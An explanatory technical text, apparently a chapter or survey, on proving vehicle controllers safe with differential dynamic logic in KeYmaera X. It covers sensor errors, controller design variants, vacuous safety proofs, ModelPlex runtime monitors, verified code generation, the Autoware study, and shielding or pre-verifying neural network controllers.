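Half a metre of position error hardly affects the car, whose safety depends almost entirely on its brakes, but smaller errors matter a great deal to a slow robot in a tight space. For the robot 25 centimetres from a door frame, a possible error of 20 centimetres lowers the earlier speed limit of 0.61 m/s to 0.22 m/s. With a possible error of 25 centimetres, the robot never passes the test for setting off.

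Even these variants assume some exactness. Mitsch and colleagues proved safety under each kind of error separately, so a robot with all three needs a further proof. The braking factor is assumed constant between two decisions, which excludes a patch of ice that begins mid-cycle. The robot with the inexact speed sensor must still detect without error when it is standing still, because only then may it turn on the spot or stay put without braking. All the variants also take the obstacle's position as exact. Mitsch and colleagues leave errors in the measured distance for future work, though they expect them to be easier to handle than errors in the robot's own position.

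The proofs also assume hard limits on sensor error, which real sensors seldom have. Engineers can choose a limit that the error rarely exceeds, such as two standard deviations, but then the guarantee holds only with some probability. For normally distributed errors, about one reading in 22 falls outside two standard deviations, so a robot that takes ten independent readings a second would break the assumption about every two seconds. Most of these moments would be harmless, since a collision also requires an obstacle at the critical distance moving straight at the robot, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

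The robust formulas of Abou El Wafa and Platzer need no error margins, but they withstand only infinitesimally small disturbances, so a position error of half a metre still has to appear in the model.

### Five versions of one controller

The Zenseact study shows how much can depend on a small design decision. In all five designs, a small safety controller checks the requests of the main driving software. Another component supplies a critical point and, in two of the designs, a speed limit that applies beyond it, much like the movement authority of a train. The model represents the main software as an arbitrary choice within limits, so it could be a neural network.

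| Design | Requirement at the critical point | When the safety controller passes the request on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the car has stopped | it could accelerate fully for T seconds and still brake in time |
| 2 | the car is slow enough | as in design 1 |
| 3 | the car has stopped | it could follow the request for T seconds and still brake in time |
| 4 | the car is slow enough | as in design 3 |
| 5 | the car has stopped | the braking it would need after T seconds is within the ordinary limit |

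Changing design 1 into design 3 produced the faulty formula described earlier, which could let a gently braking car overshoot the line mid-cycle. Design 5 was meant to be design 3 with the test expressed as a deceleration instead of a distance. But its proof also had to assume that the main software's ordinary braking limit is weaker than the safety controller's emergency braking. If someone set the ordinary limit to 9 m/s² in a car whose emergency braking achieves only 8, the test would accept situations in which only a deceleration of 9 could save the car.

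The printed version of design 5 can also let a car cross the line. It computes the braking needed as the square of the speed after T seconds, divided by twice the gap that remains. Suppose a car is half a metre from the line at 2 m/s, and the test checks whether it can hold that speed for half a second. The car would end up half a metre past the line, so the gap is −0.5 metres and the braking needed comes out as −4 m/s². That is below any limit, so the test passes. Selvaraj and colleagues report that KeYmaera X proved the design, so the file they gave it presumably contains a condition that the article omits, and an engineer should implement the version in the file rather than the printed one.

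All five designs are safe if the assumptions hold, so the choice between them depends on how they drive. Selvaraj and colleagues wrote the comparison as a formula about the distances at which the designs begin to intervene. In addition to the earlier result for designs 1 and 3, KeYmaera X proved that design 3 never intervenes earlier than design 5. The formula contains no program, so the proof needed no invariant.

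In the earlier example (holding 30 m/s, emergency braking of 8 m/s²), design 1 intervenes at 75.3 metres, design 3 at 71.25, and design 5, with an ordinary braking limit of 4 m/s², at 127.5. Either design 1 or design 5 can intervene first, depending on the ordinary limit. If it were 7.9 m/s², design 5 would wait until 72 metres, later than design 1.

The comparison measures only how late the controller steps in, but a passenger may care more about how hard it brakes. As written, the designs always intervene with full emergency braking. Selvaraj and colleagues also proved a gentler variant safe, in which the controller may brake at any rate between what the situation requires and the maximum. At 30 m/s with 75 metres left to stop, it could choose any rate from 6 to 8 m/s².

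### From assumptions to driving conditions

The operational design domain of an automated vehicle is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. Developers have to write it down early, and Selvaraj and colleagues note that there is no standard procedure for finding the conditions that belong in it. They use the proofs as a source. Their example is a car that drives itself within its lane at up to 100 km/h, and each assumption in the model becomes a demand on some other part of the car or a restriction on where it may drive:

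- The main software must keep its requests within the stated limits.
- The component that supplies the critical point must never report one closer than the stopping distance.
- The motion control must carry out the acceleration it receives.
- The car must not roll backwards, which rules out steep roads with little grip.

Because of the demand on the critical point, a car's sensor range and braking limit its speed. A car travelling at 100 km/h that recognises obstacles at 80 metres must brake at 4.8 m/s² or more to stop in time. If a road allows only 3 m/s², the developers must either exclude it from the domain or limit the car to 79 km/h. A purely verbal domain, such as the article's example "in Gothenburg during daytime", would contain neither figure.

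The demands still have to be met, and Selvaraj and colleagues only sketch how. They suggest that the critical point could be the position of the nearest object ahead plus a margin d. This puts the point beyond the object, so the car would reach it only after a collision. The margin should be subtracted. For a moving car ahead, they assume that it brakes with "at least" B, but the formula is safe only if it brakes with at most B. They do not claim to have proved this component, and trying to prove it would probably have exposed both slips.

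### An obstacle that moves out of the way

An assumption can also be reasonable by itself and still make a proof worthless. Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2024), in *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe*, analyse two ways in which this happens. Their main example is a simplified version of the Zenseact controller, with one essential term missing:

```
road     =  m := *;  ?(v² ≤ 2b(m − x))
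driver   =  a := *;  ?(−b ≤ a ≤ A)
control  =  if m − x < v·T + A·T²/2  then  a := −E

v = 0 ∧ x ≤ m ∧ limits on the parameters
      →  [(road; driver; control; plant)*] x ≤ m
```

The obstacle is at m, b is the ordinary braking limit and E is the emergency braking, which is harder. The plant is the same as for the stop line. The test in the first line lets the obstacle take any position that leaves the car room to brake. This seems fair, since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of the car.

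The controller is bad because it checks whether the car could pass the obstacle within the next cycle but doesn't account for the room the car needs to stop. KeYmaera X still proves the formula, with x ≤ m as the loop invariant.

For example, let A = 2 m/s², b = 3 m/s² and T = 1 s. The car is at rest at 0 m with an obstacle at 1 m, and the driver part requests an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². Even full acceleration would take the car only to 1 m, so the controller allows the request. One second later the car is at 0.9 m, moving at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop but has only 0.1 m, so it can no longer avoid hitting the obstacle, even though the obstacle is stationary.

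But the next round begins with the road program, which tests that the obstacle is at least 0.54 metres away. The old position, m = 1, fails this test, so the model discards every run in which the obstacle stays where it was. In the remaining runs the obstacle is at 1.44 or beyond, so the controller has in effect moved it out of the way.

At higher speeds the result is absurd. With A = 2, b = 8, E = 9 and T = 0.5, the test on the obstacle guarantees more room than the car can cover in one cycle whenever the car is faster than 8.5 m/s. The controller in the model therefore never brakes above that speed, yet it is proved safe. On a real road, a lorry parked ahead would stay where it is, and the car would start to brake about 15 metres before it and hit it at 25 m/s (90 km/h) or more.

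The trouble lies in the invariant. x ≤ m is true in many states from which the car cannot stop, and in those states the road program has to come to the rescue. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore demand that the obstacle must never be forced to move. They describe the moves that must always remain open to it by a relation R. For an obstacle, R(m, m₁) could be m ≤ m₁, which means that it may stay where it is or move further away. The condition is:

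```
for all x, v, m, m₁:     J ∧ R(m, m₁)  →  ⟨road⟩ m = m₁
```

So whenever the invariant J is true, the road program must have a run that puts the obstacle at m₁. Selvaraj and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that if J satisfies this condition and each round preserves J, then the driver, the controller and the motion preserve J by themselves after every move that R permits.

The condition fails if J is x ≤ m, and the state above (x = 0.9, v = 1.8, m = 1) is a counterexample. The condition holds if J is the stopping condition v² ≤ 2b(m − x), but then the proof of the round fails, because the bad controller lets the car accelerate out of J.

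The five designs from 2022 contain the same kind of test on the critical point but avoid this error, at least where the car has to stop. Their test and loop invariant are the same formula, so whenever the invariant holds, the critical point can stay where it is.

In the most common case, a simpler precaution is to replace `road` with `road ∪ ?true`, which lets the obstacle do nothing, whatever the test requires. Modellers already regard such default cases as good practice. The general condition also covers obstacles that must be free to do more than stand still, but someone has to choose R, and if R permits too few moves, the condition is easy to satisfy and nearly useless.

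### A controller with nothing to do

In the second faulty model, the same bad controller works with a very careful driver part. Besides keeping within its limits, the requested acceleration must not take the car further in T seconds than its present stopping distance:

```
v + a·T ≥ 0   →   v·T + a·T²/2 ≤ v²/(2b)
v + a·T < 0   →   a ≤ −b
```

This could be a real design requirement for the main software. Together with the test on the obstacle, though, it already guarantees safety for the next cycle, because the obstacle is at least one stopping distance away and the car covers at most one stopping distance. So x ≤ m still holds after the cycle without the controller, and KeYmaera X again proves the formula, this time without testing the controller at all.

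The requirement restricts the car even more than that. The car starts at rest, so v is zero and the first line allows no positive acceleration, which means the car never moves in the model.

The obvious safeguard, a proof that the program has at least one run that ends safely, does not help here. Such a run exists, since the car can simply stay where it is. Selvaraj and colleagues instead take the controller out and ask whether anything goes wrong:

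```
for some x, v, m, a:     J ∧ ⟨road; driver; plant⟩ (J is false)
```

If the car can leave the invariant without the controller, the controller has something to prevent. If it cannot, the safety proof gives no evidence about the controller. A stricter version of this test, for larger models, first checks whether some request breaks the invariant and then whether some motion fails to restore it. A failed proof then shows which component's assumptions are too strong.

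One troublesome state is enough to satisfy this condition, even if the car cannot reach that state from the start. A model in which the car can never set off could satisfy it, so a separate proof that the car can get somewhere is still useful.

Both conditions contain diamond formulas, which KeYmaera X supports less well than box formulas (*RDFdL*, 2026). The proofs remain manageable because these diamonds contain no loops and the motion has a polynomial solution.

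### Applying the conditions

Selvaraj and colleagues also corrected the controller, by adding the missing braking distance to its test, and put all three models through the checks:

| Model | Loop invariant | Safety proof | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle gives way | x ≤ m | succeeds | the obstacle is not free to stay |
| Obstacle gives way | stopping condition | fails | the obstacle is free to stay |
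| Controller has nothing to do | x ≤ m | succeeds | the controller is not needed |
| Corrected controller | x ≤ m | succeeds | the obstacle is not free to stay |
| Corrected controller | stopping condition | succeeds | both hold |

With the weak invariant, the safety proof succeeds for the good controller and both bad ones, so it does not distinguish between them. A reader of a dL proof should therefore check the loop invariant as well as the theorem. For this car, the right invariant is also what control engineers call the maximal control invariant set, the largest set of states within which some choice of control can keep the car forever. Formulas for such sets exist for several simple kinds of motion, and provers could use them as invariants.

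An example built to be faulty is a mild test, so Selvaraj and colleagues also examined a model they had not written, the corrected European train model of Platzer and Quesel. The control centre corresponds to the road, the speed regulator to the driver, and the automatic protection to the controller. They proved both conditions in KeYmaera X. The centre can always keep the end of a movement authority where it is or move it further away, and without the automatic protection the regulator could drive the train into a state that violates the invariant.

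They call this result unsurprising, and the train model shows why. Its rule for new authorities does not depend on the train's position or speed, so a reckless train cannot take any options away from the centre. In the faulty car model, the test on the obstacle contains x and v, which the controller influences. For this reason, an assumption about the surroundings that mentions the vehicle's own state deserves a second look, though many models need such an assumption.

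This problem also occurs outside dL. In reactive synthesis, a computer constructs a controller from a formula of the form "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the requirement holds". A controller can satisfy this formula by making the assumption false. Researchers in that field have encountered such controllers and found no complete remedy. A program that searches for dL controllers could find similar ones just as easily, because the safety formula does not rule them out.

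Checking the assumptions while the car drives would not fix either model. With the controller that relies on a moving obstacle, the check would raise the alarm when the obstacle failed to move, at 0.9 metres in the example, which is too late for the car to stop. With the overcautious driver part, real requests would often break the assumption, and the car would brake repeatedly and unnecessarily.

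## From the proved model to running software

A dL proof is about a hybrid program, but a car runs compiled code. That code may take an action that the proved controller never would, and the car's motion may not follow the model's differential equations. Engineers who have the source code can sometimes prove that it refines the model, as Strauss and Mitsch did for their Python driving rule. Nobody can prove that the car's motion matches the model, because nobody has an exact description of a real car on a real road.

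A method called ModelPlex therefore checks the vehicle while it drives (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016). KeYmaera X turns the proved hybrid program into a formula of ordinary arithmetic, called the runtime monitor, which the car's computer evaluates with the latest measurements. If the formula is true, the safety proof covers what the car has just done. If it is false, a fallback controller takes over and usually brakes.

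Engineers already used a similar arrangement called Simplex, which switches from an experimental controller to a reliable one when something goes wrong. Platzer says ModelPlex differs because it derives its checks from the verified model by proof and also checks the physics.

### What to check

Checking the safety property itself at runtime raises the alarm too late. If the car must not pass the point m, an alarm that sounds when x > m sounds after the car has already passed it. Checking the loop invariant J, which says that the car can still stop in time, is better but also too late, because a car that has just violated J can no longer stop in time.

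Mitsch and Platzer check instead whether the proved program could have done what the car did. The monitor compares two recorded states, and a raised plus sign marks the values in the later one. If the car had acceleration a before a decision, a⁺ is the acceleration its software has chosen. The question is then a diamond formula:

```
⟨program⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ a = a⁺)
```

The formula is true if at least one run of the program leads from the old values to the new ones. The safety theorem is a box formula, so it covers every run, including this one, and the new state is therefore safe.

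The car's computer cannot evaluate this formula directly, because it would have to search through the program's possible runs and solve differential equations while the car is driving. KeYmaera X does that work in advance.

### The check for the braking car

The controller from the worked proof either accelerates at A, if the distance test χ passes, or brakes at b. KeYmaera X takes the diamond formula apart with rules much like those for boxes:

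```
⟨(?χ; a := A)  ∪  a := −b⟩  a = a⁺

⟨?χ; a := A⟩ a = a⁺   ∨   ⟨a := −b⟩ a = a⁺

(χ ∧ a⁺ = A)   ∨   a⁺ = −b
```

The choice becomes an "or" instead of the "and" in the box rule, because one branch that could have produced the command is enough. A test becomes "χ and" instead of "if χ, then". The last line contains no program and is true when the software has commanded either full acceleration when χ held or braking at b.

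This check is correct but impractical, since it rejects a driver who wants to accelerate at 1.5 m/s² when A is 2. The fault lies in the model, which knows only two commands. A wider model lets the software choose any acceleration between −b and A if χ passes:

```
control  =  (a := *; ?(χ ∧ −b ≤ a ≤ A))  ∪  a := −b
```

The arbitrary choice turns into "there is a value of a such that ...", and the equation a = a⁺ identifies that value, so the quantifier disappears:

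```
(χ ∧ −b ≤ a⁺ ≤ A)   ∨   a⁺ = −b
```

With the earlier values (30 m/s, A = 2, b = 8, T = 0.5), χ requires a gap of 75.3 metres. At 100 metres the monitor accepts a command of 1.5 m/s². At 70 metres it rejects the same command, and the car brakes at 8 m/s².

To check the motion as well, KeYmaera X applies the same steps to the whole round, control and plant together. It solves the differential equation and replaces the unknown duration with t⁺, the measured time since the decision:

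```
the controller check
∧  x⁺ = x + v·t⁺ + a⁺·t⁺²/2   ∧   v⁺ = v + a⁺·t⁺
∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T   ∧   v ≥ 0   ∧   v⁺ ≥ 0   ∧   m⁺ = m
```

Mitsch and Platzer warn that it is easy to get such conditions wrong when writing them by hand. The plant begins with `t := 0`, but the clock then runs, so it would be a mistake to require t⁺ = 0. The domain `v ≥ 0` has to hold at both the start and the end of the motion. The last condition is needed because m never changes in the model, whereas a lorry rolling backwards would change it.

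The model can repeat its round any number of times, but the monitor allows only one round between two measurements. This is stricter than necessary but still safe. However, the monitor rejects a safe car that is standing still just before the line. There χ fails, so the car may only brake, and the equation then predicts a negative speed, −b·t⁺, as soon as any time passes. Adding the choice `?v = 0; a := 0` to the model fixes this by letting a stopped car stay where it is. A car that stops partway through a cycle still fails the check, because it brakes and then stands still, while one round of the model has only one acceleration.

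For models without nested loops whose differential equations have polynomial solutions, a program can always derive the monitor. The resulting formulas are short enough for a car's computer to evaluate. The controller check for the 2011 cruise control has 78 operators, such as plus signs and comparisons, and KeYmaera X derived it in about three seconds. The check for a ground robot has 108 operators. Evaluation time grows only in proportion to a formula's length.

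### What a failed check guarantees

A controller check runs before the command reaches the engine or the brakes, and a model check runs after the motion. The car's remaining options depend on which check fails. Mitsch and Platzer describe a further check that predicts one cycle ahead.

| Check | When it runs | If it passes | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | after the decision, before the command takes effect | the model allows the command | the fallback replaces the command, and J stays true |
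| Model monitor | after the motion | the new state satisfies J | J may already be false |
| Prediction monitor | before the command takes effect | J will be true at the next check, even if the motion deviates by up to a stated amount | the fallback replaces the command in time for the model, but a deviation may still break J |

The controller monitor gives the strongest result because it can catch a bad command before the command takes effect. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) proved in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that if J is true and the fallback command passes the controller check, J is still true after the next stretch of motion, provided that the motion fits the model. In the stop-line example, full braking always passes the check, so it can serve as the fallback.

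A failed model check means that the car has moved in a way the model excludes. By the matching theorem, J would have remained true if the fallback had started at the last state that fitted the model and the motion had obeyed the model from then on, but the car has already left that state when the check fails.

Suppose the car starts to brake 60 metres before the line at 30 m/s, and ice limits its braking to 4 m/s², where the model assumes 8. After half a second the car should be doing 26 m/s, but it is doing 28, so the model check fails. The fallback is to brake, which the car is already doing, and it crosses the line at about 20.5 m/s (74 km/h). No earlier check could have given a warning, because a car that holds its speed on ice moves as the equations predict, so the monitor can detect the weaker braking only once the car brakes.

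The prediction monitor protects against bounded deviations. If the true acceleration may differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s² until the next check, the car above needs a gap of 76.3 metres instead of 75.3 to accelerate at 2 m/s². The extra metre covers the deviation over one cycle, so it is not enough if the brakes stay weaker than the model assumes all the way to the line. A car at 30 m/s that must brake at 8 m/s² to stop at the line crosses it at 7.5 m/s if it brakes at only 7.5 m/s². The safety proof has to allow for lasting weakness by using a lower b.

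Mitsch and Platzer demonstrated two of the checks on a simulated water tank that must not overflow, with a controller that ran every two seconds. After four seconds, the controller commanded too much inflow. The controller monitor rejected the command, and the fallback drained the tank instead. Later, a small unplanned inflow lasted two seconds, and the model monitor detected it only at the end. The water level was still safe because the disturbance was small. Mitsch and Platzer advise designers to revise a model whose monitor fails often.

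### Noise, and quantities that nobody can measure

No real car satisfies an equation such as v⁺ = v + a⁺·t⁺ exactly, so a usable monitor must allow some deviation. The proved model must allow the same deviation, or the proof would not cover all the motion that the monitor accepts.

To account for inexact brakes and engines, the 2018 paper adds a hidden variable for the true acceleration, which may lie anywhere within Δ of the commanded value. The car cannot measure it directly, so the monitor checks whether any permitted value is consistent with the measured speeds. Suppose Δ is 0.5 m/s² and the command is −8 m/s². A car that slows from 30 to 26.2 m/s in half a second has braked at 7.6 m/s² and passes the check. A car that slows only to 26.4 m/s has braked at 7.2 m/s² and fails. Because the monitor accepts braking as weak as 7.5 m/s², the safety proof can assume no more than that.

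On curved paths, the monitor uses the differential invariants from the safety proof in place of the exact motion. The same idea makes the braking car's check more tolerant, because its proof needs only upper limits:

```
x⁺ ≤ x + v·t⁺ + a⁺·t⁺²/2   ∧   v⁺ ≤ v + a⁺·t⁺
```

A car slowed more than expected by a headwind now passes the check. This is correct because the car is further from the line and moving more slowly than the proof assumed.

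Sensor errors are harder to handle. If each reading may be wrong by up to Δ, the monitor checks whether the model can connect some possible true values, each within Δ of its reading. The actual values may be different even if the check passes, so the controller must choose actions that keep J true for every value within Δ of the reading. Mitsch and Platzer proved that the two conditions together preserve J.

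Comparing only neighbouring readings leaves room for slow drift. Suppose a lorry ahead drives at a constant speed, and the radar's error is at most 1 m/s. Two correct readings can then differ by up to 2 m/s. If the radar reports 20, 20.8, 21.6 and 22.4 m/s, each step passes, although no constant speed is within 1 m/s of all four. A monitor that remembers the possible range catches this:

| Reading | Speeds this reading allows | Speeds all readings so far allow |
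|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 19 to 21 | 19 to 21 |
| 20.8 m/s | 19.8 to 21.8 | 19.8 to 21 |
| 21.6 m/s | 20.6 to 22.6 | 20.6 to 21 |
| 22.4 m/s | 21.4 to 23.4 | none |

The monitor needs to store only the two ends of the range, not the whole history. With ordinary sensor noise, the range tends to shrink over time, so the estimate of the true speed improves.

Such monitors make mistakes. In simulations of the European train model with noisy sensors, every step that passed fit the model, but about 2% of the normal steps raised an alarm. For the water tank, about 6% of the steps that passed were violations, and about 7% of the normal steps raised an alarm. The formulas can also get large. The check for a ground robot with inexact sensors has 10,980 operators.

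If a camera misses a pedestrian altogether, this violates the limit Δ, but the monitor raises no alarm because it can compare only the values it receives.

### From formula to machine code

The monitor is still a formula about real numbers, but a computer rounds. If χ requires 75.3125 metres and rounding turns this into 75.31, a car with a gap of 75.311 metres passes a test that it should fail. With interval arithmetic, the computer accepts x ≤ m only if the upper bound of x is at most the lower bound of m, so rounding can cause an unnecessary alarm but not a false pass. Interval arithmetic is another reason to avoid exact equations in a monitor, because two quantities known only to within an interval can never be shown to be equal.

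The monitor's code could also contain a mistake, and so could the compiler that translates it. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built a chain of tools from the proved model to machine code, with a proof for each link. KeYmaera X supplies the safety proof. According to the project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Isabelle/HOL is used for the proofs about interval arithmetic and for a verified proof checker that rechecks the KeYmaera X proof. The chain also uses a third prover, HOL4.

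The remaining assumptions about the vehicle are mostly physical. Bohrer and colleagues say safety depends only on whether the physical environment behaves as modelled, which the monitors check during the run. They also ran the controller and its monitors on commodity robot hardware, so the method does not need a special computer. However, tests on a small robot do not show whether a simple model fits a car's tyres and brakes. The guarantee for the code carries over to a larger vehicle, but engineers have to establish again that the model fits each vehicle's motion.

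### When the alarm sounds too often

Bohrer and colleagues used the VeriPhy tools to build a waypoint follower for ground robots, and their results show how much it matters that the model fits the vehicle's motion. On the fast simulated track, the motion check failed most of the time, so a fallback that took over at each failure would have driven the robot more often than the main controller did.

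Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore use a filter that tolerates some failures. It combines theorem proving with numerical reachability analysis and checks two kinds of safety at once:

- **Long-term safety:** the vehicle is in a state from which it can stay safe from now on.
- **Short-term safety:** the vehicle stays safe over the next stretch of driving.

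The vehicle may violate long-term safety for a while as long as it is safe in the short term. Meanwhile the fallback, a model predictive controller, steers it back to a state that is safe in the long term. The controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out the start of each plan.

Lin and colleagues report that in a high-fidelity racing simulator, the car safely followed its path without hitting the edge of the track or obstacles, and recovered as intended. The filter gives up part of the original guarantee in exchange for interfering less. While the car is outside the long-term region, no theorem guarantees its safety for all later time, and it depends on the fallback to bring it back. This may be the better trade-off on a race track, since a monitor that interferes all the time would make the car useless.

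### The Autoware study

Ishii applied the method to Autoware, an open-source automated driving system that is used on real roads and was originally developed by the Japanese company TIER IV. Autoware covers the whole driving task, from the sensors to the steering. Its planning part supplies a path as a series of waypoints with target speeds, and its control part computes the steering and acceleration. Ishii modelled only the control part.

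The controller's own formulas contain trigonometry and filters that would be hard to handle in KeYmaera X, so Ishii adapted the waypoint model of Bohrer and colleagues. Ishii re-proved safety and liveness from scratch because current versions of KeYmaera X lack several commands used in the original proof scripts.

The monitor is a hand-made version of ModelPlex. Ishii changed Autoware to record its target waypoints and the vehicle's state, and a separate script later checked the recordings against the model's conditions. The tests used 163 driving tasks, each with a start and a goal, on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. Every task ran both on a simple simulator that moves the car by basic steering geometry and on AWSIM, which has a more detailed physics engine.

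The script cut each drive into windows. A window begins at every fiftieth control step and lasts until the car gets to the waypoint that was its target at the start. With permitted errors of 0.2 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, the windows divide as follows:

| What happened in the window | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| The start did not meet the theorem's conditions | 9.4% | 11.2% |
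| All conditions held, and the car reached the target | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions held, but the car missed the target | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A condition failed, but the car reached the target | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition failed, and the car missed the target | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The zeros also appear at every other setting Ishii tried. They are reassuring but not surprising, because one of the conditions keeps the car in a narrow strip around the arc to the waypoint, and a car that passes the waypoint inside this strip cannot miss it by more than the permitted error. The zeros therefore mainly confirm that the recording and checking work.

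The 84% and 77% say more, because they measure how often the real software behaves like the proved model. The match depends on the chosen margins:

| Permitted errors | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m and 0.8 m/s | 63.9% | 43.7% |
| 0.2 m and 0.2 m/s | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| 0.8 m and 0.8 m/s | 84.9% | 80.7% |

Wider margins help only up to a point. A larger position error widens the strip, but in the model the car must also be at the right speed that much earlier. Ishii concludes that margins of 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s best describe the controller's accuracy.

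Planning or control failures left no recordings for 7 of the 163 tasks on the simple simulator and 19 on AWSIM, and the percentages exclude these tasks. The earlier conference version counted 41 AWSIM tasks as failed. Ishii attributed this to a probable fault in how the tests were run, repeated those tasks and corrected the figures, and the conclusions stayed the same. The remaining AWSIM failures were more common on curves with a radius under 5 metres, and their cause is still unknown.

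The script also checked less than a full model monitor would. It tested the car's state and commands against the model's conditions but did not compare the measured motion with the differential equations. This matters little on the simple simulator, which moves the car by nearly the same equations, but it matters more on AWSIM or a real car, whose motion does not follow them as closely.

Because the checks ran on recordings, they could not intervene. Ishii says they are light enough to run in the car, but in one window in six on the simple simulator, and more than one in five on AWSIM, the car either started outside the theorem's conditions or violated one during the window. An online version would need a fallback for those cases, and the theorem doesn't cover a fallback that starts outside the invariant. It would also need a second theorem about other road users. Ishii's theorem covers path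 following and leaves collision avoidance to future work, so if Autoware's planner produced a path that hit a pedestrian, a car that followed it perfectly would pass every check.

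## Neural networks at the wheel

A neural network uses layers of simple units to turn numbers, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, into other numbers, such as a score for each possible action. A training program adjusts the weights that connect the units. In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator and receives rewards, such as for driving fast, and penalties for crashing. The training program changes the weights to raise the total. The trained network can drive well, but nobody has written down the rules it follows, so engineers have no readable program that they could prove refines a dL model.

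A proved control envelope still helps, because its controller monitor uses only the vehicle's state and the command. The envelope doesn't determine which safe action is best, but a network can learn that from experience. Engineers can combine the two by overriding the network's unsafe commands, restricting its choice to safe ones, or proving before the first drive that it never gives an unsafe command.

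### Overriding the network or narrowing its choice

Overriding works as in the previous section, with braking as the fallback. This wastes information when the controller is a network, because the network has also scored the other actions. In the earlier highway example, both cars travel at 30 m/s, with b = 6, B = 8 and T = 0.5. Accelerating at 2 m/s² needs a difference in position of 44 metres, and holding the speed needs 38.75. Suppose the difference is 40 metres, and the network scores accelerating highest and holding the speed second. An override brakes at 6 m/s² or more. A shield rules out accelerating and lets the network's second choice through, so the car holds its speed.

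Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, call their version of this idea justified speculative control. It works during training as well as afterwards, which matters because reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, and an error in a real car can be a crash. Each cycle has four steps:

1. The model monitor checks whether the last stretch of motion fitted the proved model.
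2. If it did, the controller monitor removes every unsafe action, and the learning program chooses among the rest.
3. If it did not, the learning program may choose any action at all.
4. The vehicle carries out the action, and the program learns from the result.

Fulton and Platzer proved that the vehicle stays safe as long as its motion fits the model, whichever learning algorithm is used. The envelope must always allow at least one action, or the learner will have none to choose from.

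The third step looks reckless, but Fulton and Platzer argue that once the model has turned out to be wrong, its list of safe actions can no longer be trusted either, and a learned action may be better than a proved one. It may also be worse, and the theorem can no longer be used to tell which. To guide the learner, they turned the monitor's yes-or-no answer into a number and used it as a reward for getting back to situations the model describes. In preliminary experiments with a simple cruise control, this reduced the number of unsafe states. Where the model was accurate, the shielded learner also found safe behaviour faster than the unshielded one.

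### Proving the network safe before it drives

A shield has to run for as long as the vehicle does. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, instead check the network in advance, using a method they call VerSAILLE. Suppose a dL proof shows that an envelope is safe, with J as the loop invariant. Their theorem states that if the network's output passes the controller monitor for every input that satisfies J, then the system stays safe for trips of any length when the network replaces the envelope.

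The proof describes the network as a hybrid program that picks an arbitrary output and then tests that it is the one the network computes. If the check succeeds, this program refines the envelope in every state the system can reach, so the safety proof carries over. Nobody has to write the program out or load it into KeYmaera X.

The very small car from the first section shows what the check involves. Its position p must stay positive, and the monitor requires p + T·v > 0. Take T = 0.5 and a network with a single unit, which computes

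```
v  =  −3·max(0, p − 1)
```

The function max(0, x), called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. Up to p = 1 the unit's output is zero, so the car stands still and passes the test. Above that, v = −3p + 3 and p + T·v = 1.5 − 0.5p, which is positive only if p is below 3. At p = 4 the car drives backwards at 9 m/s and is half a metre past zero when the network's next decision is due. All inputs from 3 upwards are unsafe, and together they form a counterexample region.

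Real networks have hundreds of units, but a ReLU network is always made up of such linear pieces. There are many pieces, however, and the conditions for a real car are curved because they contain v². NCubeV, a tool built by Teuber and colleagues, first encloses the curved conditions between straight lines. It then passes the simplified conditions to an existing network verifier, which reports regions that may be unsafe. In each of these regions the network is a single linear formula, so NCubeV can substitute that formula and check the original curved conditions exactly with an arithmetic solver. The method misses no unsafe input, and this last step removes the false alarms that the straight lines cause.

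The theorem covers networks with most activation functions in use, but the tool handles only ReLU networks. Both treat the network as a function on exact real numbers, so neither accounts for rounding in the car's computer.

### Cruise control, aircraft and an airship

Teuber and colleagues first tried the tool on a cruise control that follows a car moving at constant speed. The tool took between 47 and 300 seconds to check each of two networks, with two and four layers of 64 units, depending on how finely it approximated the curves. The larger network was unsafe for about 3% of its inputs, and simulations started in the unsafe regions led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues then trained it further, starting about 13% of the practice runs in those regions. After two rounds, the tool certified the network everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with almost equal speeds, where an emergency brake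 can take over.

They also gave the retrained network to four numerical reachability tools. Only NNV proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for a tenth of a second when starting from 0.009% of the states. NCubeV took 124 seconds to prove the car safe from all the states for unlimited time. The comparison slightly favors NCubeV, because a person had already supplied the loop invariant and the dL proof.

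The example is unrealistic for a road car. The braking and acceleration limits are both 100, about ten times gravity if the units are metres and seconds. The check also covers only gaps up to 100, so the model includes a test that discards every run in which the car falls further back. The guarantee applies again once the car returns to a state that satisfies the invariant.

The second case used published networks that encode a vertical collision-avoidance strategy for aircraft. There is one network for each piece of previous advice, each with six layers of 45 units. The envelope was the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. For intruders in level flight, the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe whenever they gave any advice. The other six had between 5,259 and 49,428 unsafe regions each. In one case, a pilot who has been told to climb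 is then told to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later. Checking a network took between 17 minutes and five and a half hours. When the intruder climbs or descends, even the two networks that were safe for level flight have unsafe inputs.

The clearest example of the limits of testing was a controller that Teuber and colleagues trained to steer a Zeppelin in random wind. It did very well on average, but the tool showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the input space because it could not cope with unlikely gusts.

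### The highway experiment

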